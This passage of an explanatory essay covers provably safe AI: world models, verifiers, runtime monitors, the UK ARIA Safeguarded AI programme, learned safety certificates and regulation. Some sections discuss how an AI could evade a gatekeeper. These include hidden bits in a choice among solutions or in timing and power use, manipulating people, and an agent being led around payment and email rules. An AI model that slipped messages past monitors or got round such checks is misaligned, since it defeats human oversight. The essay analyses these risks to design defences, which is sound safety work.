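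The sceptic then asked whether a readable world model as capable as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would be useful. Skalse thought it would teach researchers a lot about how to write intelligent programs but would prove little about safety. GPT-3's knowledge is broad but shallow, and a safety proof usually needs deep knowledge of one subject. On this view, people would build a separate specialised model for each use. That plan is reasonable for a drug-design system, but it does not provide a gatekeeper for an AI that people can ask about anything.

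Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that an AI can carry out dangerous plans reliably only if the world is predictable enough to model. This argument has some force even where individual people are unpredictable. Suppose an AI sends 1,000 fraudulent emails, and each recipient has an independent 1% chance of being deceived. The probability that at least one is deceived is 99.996%. A gatekeeper that knows the 1% figure can predict the fraud's success as well as the AI can, without knowing anything about the individual recipients.

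But a dangerous planner can manage with much less knowledge than a gatekeeper needs. An AI without the 1% figure can send some emails and count the replies, while the gatekeeper needs the figure before the first email goes out. As with DNA orders, the planner needs only one route that works, but the gatekeeper has to judge every route proposed to it. And a model that is wrong 10% of the time may be good enough to make a plan that works nine times in ten, which is already very dangerous. To certify that the risk of harm is below one in a million, the gatekeeper needs a model whose errors are 100,000 times rarer.

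The argument also covers only harm that an AI causes deliberately. It does not cover accidents, which happen most easily where nobody can predict the results. Finally, an accurate model may exist only inside the AI, in a form that nobody can read, and a gatekeeper cannot use it until somebody extracts it. So the argument gives a reason to think that good models are possible in principle, but very little reason to expect people to have one in time.

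### The rules of chess and the player

If nobody can build the world model, developers could try to use *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how networks compute their answers, to extract the AI's policy in a form people can understand, and then prove its safety directly. Dalrymple and his co-authors count this as a rival approach because it needs no separate world model. They think it may often be harder. For example, the rules of chess are much simpler than a full account of how to play it well, and the axioms of geometry are much simpler than a program that is good at proving theorems from them.

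Skalse develops the chess example, in which people want to be sure that nobody can beat a chess program within a certain number of moves. One way is to have strong players look for a win and retrain the program whenever they find one, but they may miss a winning strategy. The other way is to train a network to learn the rules of chess, measure how often it gets them wrong, and verify the program against the learned rules. The measured error rate is much easier to trust than a search for winning strategies, because the rules are much simpler than the strategies. During play, a runtime monitor can compare each move with the learned rules and stop the program if the two don't match.

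The opponent may make any legal move, and the world model assigns no probabilities to those moves, which makes this a case of pure Knightian uncertainty. If the opponent has about 30 legal moves each turn and the program's reply to each is fixed, five moves by the opponent give 30⁵, or about 24 million, lines of play, and a computer can check them all. Twenty moves give 3.5 × 10²⁹, far too many to check one by one, so the verifier would need a cleverer argument even though the world model is nearly perfect.

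Skalse admits that a few errors will remain in the learned rules, and that the chess program might be exploiting them. This is the same danger as with a proxy, because a model that is wrong about one position in a million is excellent unless something is searching for that position.

Chess is also a favourable case for the world-model route because its rules are short and complete. For an AI that gives advice, the world model would have to cover medicine, law and human nature, which are not obviously simpler than a policy of giving sensible advice. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the easier route has to be determined empirically for each domain. Skalse, who was working on readable policies, expects some unreadable parts to remain in any competitive system. Skalse would also accept rules of thumb without a deeper justification, such as starting a maze from the exit, if people can understand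 the rule itself.

### Why chatbots are a poor fit

Ammann thinks guaranteed safety is out of reach for chatbots because natural language is too open a domain for a formal specification of safety. The hope is that many narrow applications can together cover a wide range of uses instead.

Hatfield-Dodds mainly criticizes this concession in *All of Zac Hatfield-Dodds's Comments + Replies*, a collection of forum comments. The complaint is that advocates describe closed, well-understood domains when they discuss whether the approach is feasible, but when they discuss why it matters, they say that current and near-future AI, including chatbots, needs rigorous guarantees. Hatfield-Dodds adds that these arguments often come from different advocates, which makes the complaint fairer but also weaker, since each advocate may be consistent.

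Hatfield-Dodds, who had earlier given the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, makes two further objections. The first is that runtime monitors would be pointless if anyone believed in the guarantee. This is a poor objection, because the guarantee depends on the world model, which the monitor checks. The second is that the whole approach is "vaporware", a product that people announce but never deliver. Another commenter called that unfair because the paper was less than a year old and several funded projects had only just begun. Hatfield-Dodds wanted to see a demonstration, which is still the right thing to ask for with a general-purpose AI.

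Ammann had said that the approach is for AI that can exploit human psychology. Another critic, who had studied how to generate programs automatically from specifications, asked how one would build a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI will not exploit it.

The robot arm's shield could allow for every movement a person might make because a hand has a maximum speed, but nobody knows of a similar limit for persuasion. If the world model treats any reaction to a message as possible, the verifier has to block every message. If the model assumes a narrower range of reactions, somebody has to show that no message can push a person outside that range.

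Ammann's post offers a partial answer in a passage about hidden messages. If an AI must prove that its solution is the only correct one, it can only give that solution or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit of information. If there are 1,024 equally good solutions, the AI's choice among them can convey ten bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Ammann would accept a small, known number of bits where uniqueness is too hard to prove.

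One reader turned this into an assumption about psychology, that a person is safe from manipulation by any message shorter than N bits. Nobody knows a safe value for N, and a thousand bits in a minute may be more dangerous than a thousand spread over a year. The AI could also send information through the time it takes to answer or the electricity it uses, so the world model would have to include both.

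A limit of this kind rules out conversation, because a 100-word reply with 1,024 possible words at each position can carry 1,000 bits. The critic had foreseen this and asked what share of economically valuable work would remain if people used such an AI only for tasks with provably correct and unique answers. Nobody in the discussion gave a figure. The share is not zero, since a proof, a chip layout or a timetable can be worth a great deal. But many timetables may be equally good, and the specification would have to pick one in advance.

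Dalrymple's 2023 plan limits persuasion differently, by leaving how people respond to language out of the world model. The AI's search then cannot find plans that work by persuading people. One critic objected that the AI could still affect people's minds indirectly, through its changes to the world, and that this was too weak an assurance for something "guaranteed safe". Dalrymple also recognised that somebody could misuse the system by putting a detailed model of human responses back in. In the 2023 talk, Bengio makes the wider point that people may still exploit powerful AI for their own purposes even after researchers solve the technical problem.

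### Rules for an agent's tools

Developers already use a much narrower gatekeeper with AI *agents*, which are language models that act by calling tools such as an email program. Each call consists of a tool's name and a few definite values, so an ordinary program can check it against formal rules before it takes effect.

Suppose an agent handles a company's invoices and can read files, send emails and make payments. The company sets two rules:

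- A payment above £1,000 needs a manager's approval.
- After the agent has read a customer's file, it may not email anyone outside the company.

The gatekeeper keeps a record of past calls and refuses any call that would break either rule. Since the record starts empty, which breaks neither rule, it always obeys both, whatever the language model proposes and however badly someone has misled it. The world model in this proof is only a list of the tools and what they do, and it doesn't include a model of the AI or of human psychology.

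That makes the proof easy, but it also limits what the rules can express. An agent can still pay a fraudster £1,800 by making two payments of £900. If the company anticipates this, it can limit the total paid to any one recipient in a month. But no limit on amounts can express the rule that an invoice must be genuine, because that depends on facts outside the record. The second rule has the same weakness. It stops the agent from emailing a customer's details to a stranger, and also from answering the customer, but it doesn't stop the agent from emailing the details to a colleague with a plausible request to forward them.

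The proof also assumes that the agent can act only through calls whose effects the gatekeeper can predict. If the company adds a tool that runs any program the agent writes, a single permitted call could send emails and make payments without being recorded as either. To prevent this, the company can run those programs in an isolated compartment with no network connection, like the camera software on the verified quadcopter. Otherwise the gatekeeper must predict what an arbitrary program will do, which again requires a world model nearly as capable as the agent.

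## The British programme to build the three parts

The rules for an agent's tools are easy to prove because their world model is a short list. In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research, began trying to extend this kind of proof to power grids, supply chains and other complicated systems. Its Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million and runs until the end of 2027. Dalrymple was the programme's first director.

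### The plan of 2024

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, set the programme a concrete goal. In at least one narrow field, an AI behind a gatekeeper would do better than existing operations and also be more robust, and full use in that field would be worth billions of pounds. The candidates included balancing an electricity grid, managing a supply chain and allocating radio channels in a mobile network. Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas, each of which answered a common doubt:

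| Technical area | The doubt | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding: a language for world models and specifications, with a proof checker | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Continuing, with more money |
| Machine learning: AI that helps write models, finds proofs and trains controllers | Provably safe AI could not compete with ordinary AI | Cancelled |
| Applications: working products in particular industries | Nobody would use them | Moved from physical systems to cybersecurity |

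The language had to let experts in different fields write models that fit together. For example, a lockdown changes demand for electricity, so a model of an epidemic should connect to a model of the grid. AI would help draft the models, and people would audit them.

A typical specification would limit the probability that the AI injures somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. This limit does not cover harm that the AI fails to prevent. A controller that did nothing while the grid failed would meet the specification, so engineers also have to specify the task it must perform.

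Dalrymple wanted applications in which scientists already agree on how the system works and can measure it, and in which small differences in starting conditions do not greatly change the outcome. The difficulty should be that "there's just a lot of moving parts". These criteria rule out most of medicine. Weather prediction, another candidate, fits them poorly, although a model can put a limit on the chance of a storm without forecasting any particular one.

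The programme also had a political purpose. Dalrymple modelled the choice facing countries and companies that could either race ahead or agree to use superhuman AI only with quantitative guarantees. By his estimate, they currently believe that the guaranteed approach would take 30 years of research and yield 3% of the profit from unconstrained AI, and on those terms none of them would want to cooperate. A successful programme might change their beliefs to 13 years and 6%. It would then be rational for each to cooperate as long as the others did too.

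### Why ARIA changed the plan

The programme started with a £3.5 million call for proposals on theory (ARIA, 2024). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, 7 of them now closed. Together they were to produce one dissertation-length definition of the new languages. By April 2025, nine teams were also working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

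ARIA planned to give the programme's largest single award, £18 million, to a non-profit organisation that would do all the machine learning, but it never made the award. The funding notice in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that the first phase paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals, and marks the whole area as cancelled.

Dalrymple gave the reasons in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). For a year, every leading model had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the abilities ARIA was about to pay for, and that the agency would probably choose none of the applicants. When he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" They stopped it shortly before applications closed.

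Events have supported the part of this forecast about proofs. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. But the cancelled work also included training controllers that are both verifiable and competitive. Networks often lose accuracy when researchers train them to be easy to verify, and skill at proving theorems does not remove that loss, so the second doubt in the table is still unanswered.

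By May 2026 Ammann had succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he had become a technical adviser. That month, in a second thesis also titled *Safeguarded AI*, she moved the £18 million to the tools. She also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and turned the programme towards making society more resilient.

ARIA had also dropped the planned second phase of physical applications. According to the programme update in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, those projects were meant to demonstrate a much less risky way of providing AI than a general-purpose chat service. Such a demonstration made most sense if developers might keep the riskiest AI off the open market, but they had not done so.

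The nine teams may finish their work. ARIA describes results from only one of them, SAILS, which studies medicine supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified promising uses. It is working with companies on products. This is useful groundwork for a world model, but far from a guarantee about a supply chain in operation.

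### Cybersecurity first

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals worth £20 million, explains the choice of cybersecurity. Attackers have the advantage today because they need only one way in, while defenders must secure every entry point. ARIA argues that this advantage results from how people build software and could be reversed. An attack over a network consists of sending bits to a machine, so engineers can in principle describe everything an attacker might send. Proving that the program behaves properly for every possible input would leave no flaw for the attacker to exploit through the network.

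This is a much better position than that of a DNA gatekeeper, which would need information about what each sequence does inside a body. But the argument doesn't cover attackers who trick employees, tamper with suppliers, exploit a badly configured system or measure a chip's physical emissions. ARIA estimates that attacks that don't involve deceiving people or compromising suppliers account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even complete success would leave more than half of the losses.

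ARIA eventually backed eight projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. In the eight-week cycle set out in the call, a team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, independent attackers spend a week trying to break it, and the team then reviews the results and picks a harder target. The first projects were due to start in September 2026 and finish by the end of November 2027.

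The attackers may still find flaws when every proof is correct, because the specification may be incomplete, the description of the attacker may omit a real route of attack, or part of the trusted base may fail. Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, led the HACMS programme, in which attackers tested verified aircraft.

### What the programme's leaders found hard

In an online exchange in 2023, Dalrymple called a framework for composing world models "the hard part", or at least the part to work on first, because a proof about a large system usually has to combine proofs about its parts. Engineers call one way of doing this *assume-guarantee reasoning*.

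Suppose a water company proves that its pumps will keep up the pressure as long as the voltage stays between 220 and 250 volts. The grid operator proves that the voltage will stay in that range as long as customers draw no more than 50 megawatts. Each proof depends partly on the other, because the pumps are among the customers. The engineers can avoid circular reasoning by proving that if both guarantees have held up to now, both will hold at the next moment. If both also hold at the start, they hold throughout, as the temperature range did for the thermostat.

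The two models also have to use compatible mathematics. Differential equations describe the voltage, the computer controlling the pumps works in discrete steps, and the number of customers may be probabilistic. Ammann wants a common language that can express all of these, as well as Knightian uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown. She compares this goal to the relational model of 1970, which became the foundation of modern databases.

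By 2026 the emphasis had moved to specifications and the assumptions around them. Ammann argues that as AI produces more proofs, trust depends increasingly on these, because they are the parts people still have to read. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, she writes that getting them right for a real system "remains genuinely hard". The programme is therefore working on tools that would show a reviewer unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and record where each choice came from. A small human team would use these tools to direct many AI agents.

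In both statements, the difficulty lies outside the verifier, because the assumptions include the world model. The difference is that Dalrymple was describing a mathematical problem that researchers might solve once, while somebody has to check the assumptions again for every new system.

In models of the climate, epidemics or the economy, the evidence is mixed and the causes are uncertain, so Ammann says verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. For example, an epidemic model might divide a town of 10,000 people into 9,000 who can still catch the disease, 600 who are ill and 400 who have recovered. A verifier can confirm that the three groups always add up to 10,000 and that a hospital model uses the same 600 patients. It can't confirm the model's assumption that each patient infects two others. If the true figure is three, the model will pass every check, but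 its forecast will be far too low.

Consistency checks catch mistakes, particularly when dozens of teams contribute to one model. But a consistent model can still omit things that could happen in an epidemic, so consistency alone cannot support a guarantee about one.

### Learned certificates

It may be impossible to write a conventional proof that a neural network will keep a power grid stable. Ammann hopes that AI can instead learn a *neural certificate*, a small network that, if it passes certain checks, implies that the system is safe. Researchers at the University of Birmingham are working on one family of these certificates, called supermartingales, for the programme.

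A *reach-avoid supermartingale* shows that a system will probably reach its goal and avoid danger on the way. It is a function V that gives every state a number, never below zero. To prove that the system is safe with a probability of at least 99%, V has to meet three conditions:

- V is at most 1 wherever the system may start.
- V is at least 100 in every unsafe state.
- From any other state in which V is below 100, V falls on average by at least some fixed amount at the next step, until the system reaches the goal.

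Suppose a warehouse robot starts 1 metre from its charging dock, and the edge of a loading platform is 3 metres from the dock. At each step the robot moves 1 metre towards the dock with a probability of 95%, and slips 1 metre back with a probability of 5%. This certificate works:

| Distance from the dock | V | Average V after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m (goal) | 0.1 | – |
| 1 m (start) | 1 | 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.595 |
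| 2 m | 10 | 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95 |
| 3 m (over the edge) | 100 | – |

To see why this proves 99% safety, think of V as a gambler's money in pounds.

1. The gambler starts with at most £1 and loses money on average with every bet, so the average amount at the end is also at most £1.
2. If the chance of finishing with £100 were more than 1%, that alone would bring the average above £1.
3. So the chance that V ever reaches 100, and with it the chance of going over the edge, is at most 1%.

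The robot can't wander forever either. V falls by at least 0.405 per step on average and cannot go below zero, so the robot takes an average of at most 1/0.405, or about 2.5, steps. The true chance of going over the edge is about 0.26%, so the bound is sound but loose.

The certificate works for any chance of slipping up to 9%. If the modeller knows only that the chance is within this limit, the slipperiness of the floor can be treated as Knightian uncertainty and the 99% guarantee still holds. On a wet floor with a 10% chance of slipping, the average of V rises from 1 to 1.09 at the first step, so the certificate fails. The chance of an accident is then about 1.1%, but a verifier using a model with a 5% chance of slipping would still approve the robot.

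Finding V is harder than checking it, because there are infinitely many possible functions and a small change in one place may break a condition somewhere else. The checker tests a single function and only has to look one step ahead from each state. It doesn't have to simulate long sequences of steps, and it doesn't need any information about how V was found. If a condition fails at some state, the checker can report that state, and the training program can use it to improve the next attempt.

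The easier task is still hard. A real machine has infinitely many states, so a checker may divide them into small cells and prove the conditions for each whole cell. With 100 intervals per variable, two variables give 10,000 cells and six give a trillion. Better methods need far fewer cells, but the results so far are for small machines, such as those with two to six variables in the 2026 competition for neural network verifiers. A national grid has many thousands of variables, so certificates will probably have to cover it piece by piece. That depends on the framework for composing models that Dalrymple wanted.

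### Why Dalrymple turned to another approach

In July 2026, Dalrymple explained a larger change of mind in *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. When he wrote the first version of his plan in 2022, he expected it to take five to ten years. He now thinks it would already have to be ready to prevent anyone from deploying a dangerous superintelligence.

The plan had also assumed that every country and company with enough computing power would agree to use such a method. Dalrymple dropped this assumption after Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that China had a large secret project to make its own advanced chipmaking machines. Whether or not the project succeeds, China's leaders have reason to believe it will, so he no longer expects them to accept a general slowdown. He thinks the United States and China could still agree to restrict public access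 to the most capable models, because both could keep competing.

His other reason is more hopeful. Dalrymple has long asked each new language model questions to test whether it is becoming wise as well as clever. The answers disappointed him until 2025, when those from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 seemed better. He now puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 5% and expects many well-meaning AI systems to cooperate against rogue ones. On this view, formal tools are still useful because they let the well-meaning systems prove things to one another.

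The evidence for this is weak, and Dalrymple admits that he can't pass it on to anyone else. A model could learn to sound wise because people reward it for sounding wise. Dalrymple's answer to occasional betrayals is to have several AI systems vote on each decision. If 20 systems vote and each has a one in 1,000 chance of turning against its users on a given day, a hostile majority is practically impossible, as long as the failures are independent. If one shared flaw affects all 20, the chance of a hostile majority is still one in 1,000 a day, which means one about every three years. He thinks that giving the systems different instructions is probably enough to prevent this, and that using different models would be better.

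Dalrymple still believes that guarantees are technically feasible for uses where people can reliably audit the specification. He thinks a superintelligence in a box could safely solve problems that have only one correct answer. To make the answer unique, people would add a ranked list of perhaps 50 tie-breakers. For instance, a request for a protective mask would state its cost, weight and efficiency, then ask for the smoothest design that meets them, and so on down the list. Critics of the earlier plan had asked how much economically valuable work such a restriction would leave. Dalrymple now estimates that it would leave tasks that produce 5–12% of GDP.

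One of the interviewer Nathan Labenz's two doubts about the approach was that a world model seems to move the uncertainty from one place to another. Dalrymple replied that good scientific theories are short, even though good engineering designs are enormously complicated. A superintelligence might submit a proof that nobody could follow, but the proof would rest on a scientific model that many thousands of experts could audit between them. The model would only have to support statements such as "the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1%", not simulate the future.

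This reply works well for a power grid, where the laws are known and instruments measure the important quantities, but it doesn't help much with a patient, whose condition depends on many facts that can't be derived from the laws of nature. Dalrymple's examples are mostly supply chains, aerospace, drug manufacturing and grids. He expects the first useful tools by the end of 2027.

Labenz also questioned how a collection of small proofs could make a whole society safe. Dalrymple proposed proving narrow facts that matter on a large scale. Nobody can verify that an arbitrary genetic sequence is harmless, but engineers might verify that an automated factory can make only protective masks, and enough masks would limit the damage from a virus. The example is attractive because it avoids the biology, but somebody would still have to work out which factories a society needs and persuade people to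 wear the masks.

### Should the law require a guarantee?

Dalrymple, Skalse and their co-authors think that developers should carry the burden of proof. Most testing regimes let a system go ahead unless somebody finds a serious fault. If a guarantee were required, the system would stay switched off until its developer had shown that the risk was below a level set by society. A regulator or a rival country could check the certificate without trusting whoever produced it. Tegmark would outlaw artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative bounds on its risk.

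For general-purpose AI, this would amount to a ban for the foreseeable future, since Ammann herself considers chatbots out of reach. Some supporters would welcome that, but people who do not want to wait for the benefits of such systems have a strong reason to object. So do governments that expect their rivals to ignore the rule. Dalrymple changed his mind partly because of this concern about rivals.

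Lawmakers would also have to specify what a legal limit applies to. If each system may have at most a one in a million chance of causing a disaster in a year, and 10,000 independent systems are in use, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1% a year. A company could meet any limit more easily by writing a narrow specification or an optimistic world model, just as the warehouse robot passes if its model assumes a dry floor. Regulators would therefore have to approve the model and the specification as well as check the proof, which would take expertise in every field the AI works in.

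Regulators would also face two problems that arise with DNA synthesizers: how to show that a proof is about the system actually in use, and how to check the proof without exposing secrets. Ammann lists both as unsolved. The programme funds work on them, and on how the people affected by a specification can take part in choosing it.

No AI law in force in late 2026 appears to require a guarantee of this kind for general-purpose AI, and neither do the best-known proposals. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish their procedures for managing catastrophic risks. Developers can comply with both laws through testing and documentation, without proving an upper limit on the probability of harm.
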